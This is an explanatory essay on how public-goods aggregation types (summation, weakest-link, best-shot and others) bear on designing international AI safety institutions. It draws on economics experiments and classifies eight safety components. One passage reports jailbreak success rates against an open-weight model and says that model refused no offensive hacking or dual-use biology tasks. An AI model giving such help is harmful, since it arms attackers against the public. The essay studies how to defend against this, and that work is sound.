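# Matching international AI institutions to the type of public good they must supply

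## What is an aggregation technology?

An aggregation technology is the rule by which contributions combine into the total amount of a public good, a benefit that everyone shares once somebody has supplied it. For some public goods, every country's effort adds to the total. For others, one capable country can supply the whole benefit, or one negligent country can undo the work of all the rest. Economists use these differences to explain why countries eradicated smallpox and protected the ozone layer but have done far less about climate change. Several economists argue that the kind of international institution the world builds for each good should depend on its aggregation technology.

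Their argument is relevant to AI because the safety of advanced AI is at least partly a shared benefit, and governments and researchers have proposed many international bodies to supply it, from inspection agencies to joint laboratories. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, made an early attempt to apply the theory by splitting the task of building safe superintelligent AI into components and arguing that these may belong to different types.

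### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. The economist Scott Barrett illustrates both properties with star-gazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing away from a neighbour's, and if a town dims its lights, anyone who looks up gets a better view. Public goods can be local, such as a fireworks show, or national, such as national defence (Chin, *What Are Global Public Goods?*, 2021).

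By definition, people receive the same amount of a public good whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to free ride by letting others pay. Within a country, the state can overcome this by force of law, as when it taxes citizens to fund an army. Nobody has that power over states. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and a treaty binds only the states that choose to join it. Barrett concludes that international arrangements must be self-enforcing, meaning that governments must find it in their own interest to join and comply.

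The term "global public good" is easy to apply too broadly. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* treats human rights as a global public good because people everywhere suffer in sympathy with the victims of abuses. In a review of the same name, Jonathan Anomaly (2009) objects that if the harm lay in knowing about a massacre, covering it up would also supply the good, and more easily. Anomaly would keep the term for outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments.

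### Three ways for efforts to combine

The standard theory defined the amount of a public good as the sum of what everyone contributed. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules, as Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, recount. Hirshleifer's name for such a rule was "social composition function"; Sandler (2006) identifies it with what economists now call the aggregation technology. Write xᵢ for the contribution of state i, and X for the amount of the good that everybody ends up with. The three rules are then:

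- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with city walls. If a wall's strength depends on its builders' combined work, it is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and attackers will cross at its lowest point, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the good is best-shot.

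Barrett's chapter gives international examples. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation good, because each tonne avoided counts equally, whichever country avoids it. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country is not eradicated. The knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because researchers in the United States developed two vaccines with money from a private foundation, and the whole world uses them. Polio therefore involves two goods of opposite types, the vaccine and the eradication, and an institution well suited to funding the research might not be good at eradicating the disease.

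The same efforts produce different amounts of a public good under different aggregation rules. If three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the world gets 2 units of a weakest-link good, 9 of a best-shot good or 16 of a summation good. Now suppose a donor has 3 more units to give to one of the states.

| Type of good | Level before the gift | Gift to the state at 2 | Gift to the state at 5 | Gift to the state at 9 |
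|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Summation | 16 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

With a weakest-link good, the gift is wasted unless it goes to the lowest state. With a best-shot good, it has to go to the leader, because three units would lift the middle state only from 5 to 8, still short of the leader's 9, and even five units would raise the world's level by just 1. With a summation good, the donor can ignore rank and give wherever a unit of effort costs least.

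Raising the level of a weakest-link good also takes more help as the level rises. After the gift, two states stand at 5, so the next donor has to help both of them to raise the level further. Bringing everyone up to 9 would take 11 units of outside help in total, including the gift, with 7 for the lowest state and 4 for the middle one. These figures hold each state's own effort fixed, but governments react to one another, and a state that expects help may do less for itself.

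The best-known illustration of the weakest-link rule is Hirshleifer's own. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each resident builds the dyke along their own shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Michael Brooks points out a flaw in this example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. If two owners each hold half of a square island, each has a shoreline as long as two sides of the square. The more cautious owner can also build along the boundary with the neighbour, making three sides of dyke in total, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. The good is then no longer weakest-link, but some dyke is wasted if the neighbour protects the other shore, because together they have built five sides where a joint project would have needed four.

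The objection applies well beyond islands. Whether a good is weakest-link depends on both the physical facts and what contributors can do to protect themselves separately. A country that can protect itself from a careless neighbour at a tolerable cost has less reason to pay for the neighbour to improve.

### Softer and mixed types

Arce and Sandler doubt that the strict extremes are common among international problems and prefer two less strict versions. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution counts most, but the others still count. On a shared computer network, for example, each user's virus protection helps the others somewhat, though the careless users matter most. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution counts most, but smaller ones still add something. The second polio vaccine, for example, brought benefits of its own even though the world already had the first.

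Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the 1983 paper, offers a formula that covers the ground between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight, and add them up:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the level is the plain sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the rule is weakest-link. Weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest give the cases in between. With illustrative weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three states with efforts of 2, 5 and 9 produce a level of 6.75. A gift of 3 units then adds 3 to the level if it goes to the lowest state, 1.5 if it goes to the middle one and 0.75 if it goes to the leader. Reversing the weights makes the good better-shot, and the gift then adds most if it goes to the leader.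 The softer types therefore keep the ranking of where help does most good, but help sent elsewhere still raises the level.

Economists have competing formulas for these softer types, so Arce and Sandler define them by which player should make the next contribution. In their weaker-link example, one unit from one player gives each of two players a benefit of 2, before costs. A second unit from the same player raises the benefit to 3, while a unit from the other player raises it to 4. In their better-shot example, the first unit gives each player a benefit of 4, which rises to 7 if the same player contributes again but only to 6 if the other player contributes.

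In a weighted-sum good, each weight belongs to a particular country whatever its rank, whereas Hirshleifer's formula assigns weights by rank. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the United Nations, lists acid rain reduction as an example. A country's location affects how much its emission cuts help the others.

Threshold goods yield nothing until contributions reach a set level. Sandler's example is a tsunami early-warning system, which is of little use half built. If the three states needed a total of 18 units, their 16 would produce no benefit, and adding the donor's 3 would produce all of it. A threshold can also apply to the smallest contribution instead of the sum. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) studies thresholds under both summation and weakest-link rules. Under the weakest-link rule, a generous contributor cannot make up for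 a low one.

### Restraint and common standards

In *Why cooperate?*, Scott Barrett keeps Hirshleifer's three rules under slightly different names (single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort) and adds two categories that describe what states must agree on.

Mutual restraint covers goods that exist because countries refrain from something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. It costs little or no money, so countries don't need to share the expense. The difficulty is enforcement, because each country may most prefer that all the others refrain while it does not. Barrett looks to treaties, norms and customary law to secure this restraint, according to the summary table from the book that AI Impacts reproduces.

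Coordination covers goods that exist because countries do the same thing, such as following one standard for measuring time or building oil tankers. Enforcement is seldom a problem, because once enough countries have adopted a standard, the others usually gain by following. Sweden moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road in 1967 to match its neighbours, without needing a treaty to compel it. Some standards need an organisation to choose them. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, air traffic controllers must know English as well as the local language, so that they always share a language with the pilots of international flights.

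The two additions overlap with the three rules. Barrett's 2006 chapter describes protection of the ozone layer as both a summation good and a case for mutual restraint, and a ban that a single violator could wreck would look much like a weakest-link good. The separate headings are still useful for designing institutions. A country that lacks trained inspectors needs help, whereas a country tempted to break a ban needs assurance that others are keeping to it, which more money for its own inspectors will not provide.

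### The claim that institutions should match types

Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, a survey of the economic literature, turn the typology into advice. They argue that the aggregation technology of a good, along with its other properties, influences both how likely countries are to supply it and what form of intervention it needs. In the March 2023 presentation to the United Nations, Sandler gave four of the types a prognosis and recommended remedies. The main entries are:

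| Type of good | Prognosis | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | Too little supply, because one country's contribution can replace another's | Grants and loans, support from multilateral institutions, repeated dealings among the same countries |
| Weighted sum | Less free riding; countries with the most influence on the outcome have a reason to act | Monitoring to learn how much each country's contribution matters |
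| Weakest-link | Efficient if countries have the same tastes and incomes; otherwise somebody must support the weakest, and others may free ride on that support | Capacity-building, which means giving a state the money, staff, tools or training to meet the common standard |
| Best-shot | Inequality between countries helps; several capable countries may fail to coordinate | Leadership by a rich or dominant country, or pooled effort through a multilateral organisation |

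This claim about what works needs testing. The remedies follow sensibly from the arithmetic. For example, if only the lowest contribution counts, help should go to the lowest contributor. But the arithmetic cannot show that governments behave as the prognoses predict, or that the recommended kind of institution performs better than another kind would.

Economists who share the typology also differ over the remedies. For weakest-link goods, Sandler stresses capacity-building, while Barrett puts universal minimum standards first, treats financing as necessary only in some cases, and expects enforcement to be hard unless coordination is enough. Barrett doubts that an ordinary treaty suits these goods, because they need every state to take part and states can decline to join. The World Health Organization's constitution partly addresses this problem by making health regulations binding on every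 member that does not explicitly reject them. Barrett also thinks that a good's supply depends on the number of countries that share it and the differences among them, as well as on its type.

It can also be hard to decide which type a good belongs to. Arce and Sandler class the promotion of nuclear non-proliferation as better-shot, while Barrett classes non-proliferation as mutual restraint. Barrett classes peacekeeping as a single best effort, and Sandler classes it as a summation good. On Barrett's view, peacekeeping needs a country or coalition willing to act and an agreement on who pays, while on Sandler's it needs grants, loans and some way to keep the other beneficiaries from free riding.

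## How does the type change what states contribute?

What a state contributes depends on how much its own effort adds to the good, and that varies with the aggregation technology. A model with four identical states shows how. Each unit of effort costs the state that makes it 1, and each unit of the public good brings every state a gain of b. A state that makes an effort of xᵢ therefore ends up with

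bX − xᵢ

where X is again the level of the good. The table shows how much better or worse off a state is if it contributes one unit instead of nothing.

| Type of good | b = 0.4, no other state contributes | b = 0.4, all the others contribute one unit | b = 1.5, no other state contributes | b = 1.5, all the others contribute one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
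| Best-shot | −0.6 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Weakest-link | −1 | −0.6 | −1 | +0.5 |

### When no state would pay alone

If b is 0.4, every entry is negative, so no state contributes to any of the three goods. Under summation, however, each state would be 0.6 better off if all four contributed a unit of effort, because each unit costs 1 and brings the four states a joint gain of 1.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all of them would gain if all cooperated.

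A best-shot good also goes unsupplied, even though one unit from one state would be enough for everybody. The states can solve this by splitting the cost of a single project. If each pays 0.25, each gains 0.4 and ends up 0.15 better off. If each state instead spent its 0.25 on its own project, the level of the good would be only 0.25, and each would end up 0.15 worse off.

Payments into a joint fund add up, so splitting the cost turns the best-shot good into a summation good and brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Three states could cover the cost at 0.33 each and still gain 0.07 each, so each of the four has a reason to withhold payment and hope the other three pay. The institution's main job in these cases is to arrange payment, either by making each state's share depend on the others paying theirs or by rewarding those who pay.

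The weakest-link good, by contrast, isn't worth producing at this value of b. One unit of it takes a unit of effort from each of the four states, or 4 in total, and brings a joint gain of only 1.6.

### When each state gains more than it pays

If b is 1.5, each state contributes to a summation good out of self-interest, and no institution is necessary. This holds only while the gain exceeds the cost. If a further unit would bring each state only 0.8, no state would supply it, though the four states would jointly gain 3.2. Varian shows that when the benefits of a summation good diminish in this way, adding identical contributors leaves the total contribution unchanged, while the ideal total keeps rising.

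With a best-shot good, a state that expects nobody else to act will now supply a unit and gain 0.5, but it would prefer that another state do so, which would give it 1.5. This is a game of chicken with four stable outcomes, and a different state supplies the good in each. If the states cannot settle on one of these outcomes and each leaves its decision to chance, then in equilibrium each state acts with a probability of about 13%, and the chance that nobody acts is 58%.

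So the institution has to select a provider. Money can help with this too. Cornes and Hartley (2007) show in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that payments between players can settle who supplies a best-shot good and may leave everyone better off.

With a weakest-link good, a state gains 0.5 by contributing if all the others do, and loses 1 if even one of them does not. Full contribution and no contribution are both stable. If states can choose any level of effort, any level they all match is also stable, up to the most that the least interested state would want. This is an assurance game, in which the players want the same outcome but each needs to trust the others before acting. The institution has to provide reassurance, for example by letting each state verify what the others are doing.

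A state needs more reassurance in a larger group. In this example, a state is better off contributing only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all the others will contribute. If the others act independently, each must be at least 87% likely to contribute when there are three of them, and at least 98% likely when there are 19.

Reassurance alone is enough only if the states are similar. If one of the four gained 0.4 from each unit while the other three together gained 1.5, it would contribute nothing even if it trusted them completely. The others would have to pay it at least 0.6 for each unit it contributed, which they could afford out of that gain.

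### What happens with two to four players

Economists have tested these predictions mostly on students playing for small sums. In a laboratory they can change the aggregation rule and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do with real treaties. If students fail to supply a good that they all want, that shows incentives alone can cause failure, without any hostility or conflicting interests. But the failure rates do not apply to governments, which differ in wealth and power, negotiate for years and can pay one another.

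Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules on pairs of players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987 working paper, 1989 journal article). They expected free riding to be lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot goods. When one player moved first and the other could see the choice, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. When both submitted sealed bids at the same time, the players made only partial progress towards the predicted outcomes.

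Moving in turn affects what players contribute because it removes uncertainty. In a weakest-link game, the first player can choose high effort knowing that the second will gain by matching it. In a best-shot game, the first player can contribute nothing and leave the second to supply the good.

People are also more willing to accept one party paying for everything with a best-shot good than with a summation good. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair*, had 126 students play one of three two-person games for 14 rounds, with a new partner in most rounds. Theory predicted that one player would pay for everything in each game. In the best-shot game, for example, the first player would contribute nothing and earn $1.14, while the second would buy eight units and earn $0.35. Over the last five rounds, 61% of pairs in the best-shot game reached the predicted outcome,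 compared with 17% in a summation game where the players took turns and 1% in one where they chose at the same time.

Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness. With a summation good, the players can share the work, so a player who leaves it all to the other is refusing a fairer option that would help them. With a best-shot good, a second contribution is wasted. The student players earned about $13 each, and governments have far more at stake. In a bargaining game where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, results look similar for pots from $1 to $100, which is some evidence that moderately larger sums would not change people's sense of fairness.

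*Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment much closer to the four-state model. Students in Valencia played in fixed teams of four for two sets of ten rounds. Under summation, each unit of effort returned 0.5 to every member, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. Each unit of a weakest-link or best-shot good returned 2 to every member. A team whose members all contributed the same amount would therefore earn the same under any of the rules.

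| Rule | Average contribution, as a share of what players had | Level of the good, as a share of the maximum | Earnings, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 31% | 31% | 65% |
| Best-shot | 35% | 79% | 81% |
| Weakest-link | 22% | 13% | 52% |

Players contributed more to the summation good than the zero that theory predicts, although contributions fell from 40% in the first round to 18% in the tenth. Best-shot teams would have done best if one member had contributed everything and the others nothing, which is an average contribution of 25%. They contributed more than that but got less of the good, because some members duplicated others' efforts and in some rounds nobody made a full effort. The weakest-link teams did worst, even though they were the only teams for which full contribution by everyone was a stable outcome.

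The experiment also tested whether excluding the lowest contributor from the benefits would raise contributions under each of the three rules. Average contributions rose to 88% under summation and 99% under best-shot, but only to 44% under weakest-link, where the increase was not statistically significant. Exclusion does little to help the other members under weakest-link because the lowest contribution still sets the level of the good they receive. The best-shot teams reached the maximum level but wasted money, since nearly everyone contributed in full when one member's full contribution would have been enough.

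The same remedy worked well for two of the rules and poorly for the third, which supports the claim that institutions should match the type of public good. However, the remedy is of limited use for global public goods because they are non-excludable.

### Why large groups fail at weakest-link goods

The good results for weakest-link goods in pairs do not last as the group grows. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in 1990 with a game that many later experiments copied. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. A player who chooses k in a group whose lowest choice is m earns, in dollars:

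0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70, while a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice had fallen to 1 by the fourth round, but 12 of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner reached the best outcome.

Pooling this study with later ones, Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, reports where groups stood in the fifth round:

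| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum effort of 7 | Minimum effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Larger groups require more trust, which explains much of this. For a player deciding between 1 and 7, choosing 7 is better if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A player in a pair therefore needs a partner who is just over 50% likely to choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs each of the 14 others to be about 95% likely to do so. A few doubtful players are enough to make high effort a poor choice for everyone, and large groups that fell to the lowest effort level did not recover by playing more rounds.

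Leadership helps only some groups coordinate. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) let one member of each four-person group choose publicly before the others. Some groups followed a leader who chose a high number, but most stayed at low efficiency, and volunteers did no better than leaders picked at random. In an earlier experiment they describe, one player read out a speech urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

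Some reported remedies have also failed to replicate. A 2011 experiment tested whether shared group identity could raise effort in this game. Its result was one of seven that did not hold up when researchers repeated 18 laboratory studies in economics, according to *Best practices in replication*, a case study of coordination games. The collapse of large groups is better supported, since several teams have found it independently.

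### Clear standards and public pledges

Groups of ten can succeed if everyone knows exactly what to do and pledges in advance to do it. Carlsson and colleagues gave each of ten students 20 tokens and charged everyone €15 if the group missed a threshold. The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the threshold separately, while summation required the group's total to reach a threshold ten times as high. Each student made a public but non-binding pledge before choosing how much to contribute.

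When the weakest-link threshold was known to be 15 tokens, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from 10 to 20, the average chance of success fell to 15%, and even a narrow range of 14 to 16 cut it to 46%. Under summation, groups succeeded 60% of the time with a known threshold and 50% with the 10 to 20 range, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Theory had suggested that an uncertain threshold would weaken the reason to contribute under summation, because one person can only slightly change the odds of passing it, but not under weakest-link, where each person's effort remains decisive. In practice, average contributions barely changed under either rule, but when the weakest-link threshold was uncertain, 5% of the students gave nothing, and one such student was enough to make a group fail. The summation result is less settled, because a 2012 experiment by Scott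 Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty cut success from 80% to 7%.

Without pledges, only 30% of groups reached the known threshold under either rule. Pledges raised this to 60% under summation and 90% under weakest-link. When the weakest-link threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2% to 15%. An institution supplying a weakest-link good may therefore gain a lot by stating one precise minimum and having every member publicly commit to it, because a vague standard leaves each state guessing what the others will regard as enough.

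### Growing a group from a small core

Weber tested another way to overcome the problem of size, starting with two players and adding the rest slowly. The game was almost the same as Van Huyck's, with a top payment of $0.90 a round. Five groups had twelve members from the start, and all five fell to the minimum effort. Twelve other groups began as pairs and grew to twelve, nearly always by one person at a time. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the group's past results, and everyone knew that they had. In the other three, newcomers knew nothing of those results.

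Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers were still at the maximum effort of 7 when they reached full size. Three were between 3 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers were down to 1 by the time they had eight members. Slow growth therefore helped only when newcomers knew the group's record, and even then it often failed. The evidence is thin, because the advantage over groups that started large is only weakly significant in a test that counts each group once.

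Most of the drops in minimum effort in the growing groups, 24 of 34, coincided with new arrivals. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one participant in each of four groups decide how fast to expand. All four expanded too quickly, and effort dropped. Two of them started again, expanded more slowly and reached twelve members with minimum efforts of 6 and 7.

Groups can also grow this way without a manager. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, ran a version of the game in which larger groups could earn more, players could leave their groups, and groups could merge. In most communities, small "seed" groups established a norm of full effort, kept to it through occasional lapses, and grew into large, efficient groups as doubters joined.

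For states, these results favour starting with a few that already trust one another and admitting others gradually, with a public record of what each member has done. In the laboratory, however, the students waiting to join could not lower the group's minimum, whereas a country outside a disease eradication campaign can still harbour the disease. Staged membership therefore suits a weakest-link good only if the early members can benefit from one another's efforts before everyone has joined. Countries that abolish the border controls between them can do so, because their common security depends on the weakest external border within the group, which they can strengthen without waiting for the rest of the world.

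## Which parts of AI safety belong to which type?

AI safety is a collection of goods, from research to security, and its parts do not all share one aggregation technology. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, match some of them to three types:

- **Aggregate effort**, another name for summation, could suit the development of standards for assessing safety. They compare this with the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part.
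- **Weakest-link** suits basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI. The comparison is with disease surveillance, since an outbreak in one country can spread to the rest.
- **Best-shot** might suit technical breakthroughs, such as ways to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.

The passage is only three short paragraphs of a long paper, and Blomquist and colleagues hedge the matches with words such as "could" and "might". They offer no test for deciding where a component belongs, and they leave the classification of monitoring systems to further research. An earlier review, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), distinguishes problems that depend on a single actor from those that depend on several, and this distinction can be refined into such a test.

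### A test with two questions

The table shows what happens to everyone's safety if one party does nothing and if the strongest party doubles its effort. It uses the three states from the earlier examples, with efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and the same illustrative weights for the softer types.

| Type of good | Level now | The state at 2 does nothing | The state at 9 doubles its effort |
|---|---|---|---|
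| Weakest-link | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weaker-link | 6.75 | 4.75 | 9 |
| Summation | 16 | 14 | 25 |
| Better-shot | 12 | 11.5 | 21 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If one state does nothing, a weakest-link good is lost entirely, and extra effort by the strongest state cannot make up for it. A best-shot good depends only on the strongest state's effort, so an idle state elsewhere makes no difference, and everyone benefits in full when the strongest state does more.

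The test can mislead. For example, a threshold good that needs 18 units looks best-shot because it appears all at once when the strongest state doubles its effort. When the good is restraint, the first question has to be what happens if one party goes ahead. The answers also depend on who counts as a party. If the list includes countries with no influence on a good, their inaction will never matter, and almost any good will look best-shot.

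### Eight components compared

The next table applies the test to eight safety components. Nobody has measured how these efforts combine, so the confidence levels are judgements about how well each classification holds up against the most plausible alternative.

| Safety component | Type | Confidence | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend) | Better-shot | Medium | Summation, if progress comes from many small findings |
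| Evaluation methods (designing tests of AI models) | Better-shot | Medium | Coordination, if using the same test matters more than using the best one |
| Evaluation work (running the tests) | Summation | Medium | Weakest-link, if one untested model could cause a disaster |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest-link | Medium | Weighted sum, because theft of the most capable model does the most harm |
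| Safeguards against misuse | Weakest-link | High | Weaker-link, because a leader's safeguards buy time |
| Incident reporting | Summation | High | Weighted sum, because some developers see far more incidents |
| Scientific assessment (summing up what researchers know about AI risks) | Best-shot | Medium | Summation, if each country that takes part adds credibility |
| Restraint in training | Mutual restraint, with a weakest-link structure | Low | Weighted sum, if the leader's restraint matters most |

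### Research, testing and reporting

Alignment research is a better-shot good. If a country with a small research budget drops out, the world loses little, but if a leading laboratory doubles its effort, it may find a method that everyone can use. A second project would be wasted if the good were strictly best-shot, but extra alignment projects are useful because nobody knows in advance which one will succeed. If one team has a 20% chance of solving a problem, a second independent team with the same chance raises the probability that somebody solves it to 36%, and a third raises it to 49%. Each team adds less than the one before.

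Alignment research would be closer to a summation good than a best-shot good if it advanced through many small findings that build on one another. The joint Safety Project proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) could help in either case. It would increase the scale of safety research, which suits summation, and bring together exceptional engineers, computing power and access to models, which suits best-shot.

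Evaluation methods also look better-shot, because every tester can use a good published test. Blomquist and colleagues instead place standards for safety assessment under aggregate effort, comparing them to CFC cuts. That comparison fits the use of a standard better than its design. Each tonne of CFCs that a country stopped emitting added to the total reduction, whereas a second committee drafting the same test adds little to the first one's work. Blomquist and colleagues want broad participation partly to prevent "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. That risk depends on how many countries apply a standard, though countries may be more willing to apply one they helped write.

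Running the tests is different, because a test of one model reveals little about another. Coverage therefore adds up, while repeated tests of the same model add less. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its assessment on 8 July and judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which the US developer Anthropic had released in February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same comparison on its short cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

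The agreement made the finding more reliable, and AISI added new evidence by testing the model on simulated attacks against whole networks, where it performed more like the older Opus 4.5. But two institutes could have covered more models by testing different ones. The argument for treating testing as a weakest-link good is that wide coverage helps little if the one untested model is the dangerous one.

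Incident reports add up more simply. If one developer reports nothing, the others miss the lessons of its failures but still have everyone else's. A developer with many users probably sees more incidents than one with few, so the others would miss more if it reported nothing.

A scientific assessment needs to be written only once, and no particular country has to take part. Wide participation may still matter, because governments may distrust a report that their own experts had no part in. Blomquist and colleagues read the Manhattan Declaration, a 2024 statement by AI experts, as treating scientific understanding of AI as a shared resource that gains value as more people take part.

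### Theft and misuse

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime will look for the most capable model that will give it. Among models of similar ability, the one with the weakest safeguards therefore determines what criminals can do. If its developer doesn't strengthen them, other developers' safeguards offer little protection, however good they are.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how large the differences can be. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI had also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's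 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, the reporters Baptista and Chen wrote in August 2026. Critics replied that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model. AISI explains that monitoring users and banning offenders require control over access, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights, and that anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse.

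Strong safeguards on a leading model still have some value, because they give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became widely available. Defenders can also protect their own systems, like the cautious owner in Brooks's island example. Both points favour classifying safeguards as a weaker-link good rather than a weakest-link good.

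Model weights, the numbers set during training, need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The differences between models matter more here. Suppose three developers hold models with abilities of 3, 6 and 9, and anyone can already download a model with an ability of 4. A thief gains nothing by stealing the weakest. Stealing the middle one raises the ability available to criminals from 4 to 6, and stealing the strongest raises it to 9.

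Protecting AI models from theft is better described as weakest-link than as weighted sum when several developers hold models of about the same ability, all well ahead of anything free to download. The argument for weighted sum is that the developer of the strongest model has the most to protect. But the losses do not add up, because a thief who has the strongest model has little use for the others.

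### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

Discovering a safety method is a best-shot problem, but getting it adopted can be a weakest-link problem, as with developing the polio vaccine and then eradicating the disease. Blomquist and colleagues allow for this when they suggest concentrating resources on key technical problems while making sure the solutions can spread worldwide.

A simple formula shows how the two stages interact. Let rᵢ be the quality of the best method that party i has found, and let aᵢ be how fully that party uses the best method available, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If one careless party can harm everybody, the level of safety is roughly

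S = max(rᵢ) × min(aᵢ)

Suppose three parties have found methods with qualities of 2, 5 and 9, and their levels of use are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Safety is the best quality times the lowest level of use, which is 9 × 0.2, or 1.8. If the best researchers double the quality of their method, safety rises to 3.6. If the party at 0.2 instead moves up to 0.9, safety rises to 8.1. With these numbers, help with adoption does far more good than better research, but research would do more if everyone already used a method that barely worked. Better research achieves nothing if one party doesn't use the method at all.

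The formula applies only where one party's failure can harm the others. It doesn't apply, for example, to a method that stops a chatbot from giving its users bad medical advice, because each company that adopts the method benefits whatever the others do.

Whether a method spreads also depends on how closely it is tied to AI capabilities. Alignment research and reliability improvements can make AI systems more powerful as well as safer, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so a leading developer or government may want to keep them secret. Competitors that learn of them have a commercial reason to adopt them. By contrast, leaders probably lose little by sharing incident procedures or access controls, but a careless developer may see little profit in using them.

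### Whose contribution counts?

Firms make most of the direct contributions because they train the models, store the weights and decide which safeguards to apply. States contribute mainly by regulating firms, funding research and testing models. Both firms and states have a reason to free ride.

Blomquist and colleagues extend the weakest-link category to every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, which includes nearly every country. That is too broad for weight protection and restraint in training. A country without an advanced developer has no valuable weights to lose, though it could begin to matter if a developer moved there to escape regulation.

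Restraint in training means not building a model, or stopping before it reaches a dangerous level of ability. A country that could not build such a model gives up nothing by promising restraint, so only promises from those able to build one improve safety. Among them, a single exception may be enough to undo the others' restraint. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some US laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese laboratories went ahead with theirs. This example concerns releases rather than training, but restraint by some laboratories did not stop the others.

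Confidence in this classification is low because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to be dangerous. If only the leading developer is near that level, its restraint protects everyone until a competitor catches up. If the risk instead grows with every powerful model trained, each decision not to train one helps, so restraint is closer to a summation good.

The number of capable firms is still small. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantial closed-model providers, which keep their weights private and sell access. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026, from eight firms based in the United States, China and France. All four releases from 2026 came from two Chinese firms, Z.ai and Moonshot AI.

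As in the laboratory games, a weakest-link good would be harder to supply with more developers. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a necessary safeguard in place, the chance that all of them do is 81% with four developers, 66% with eight and 44% with sixteen.

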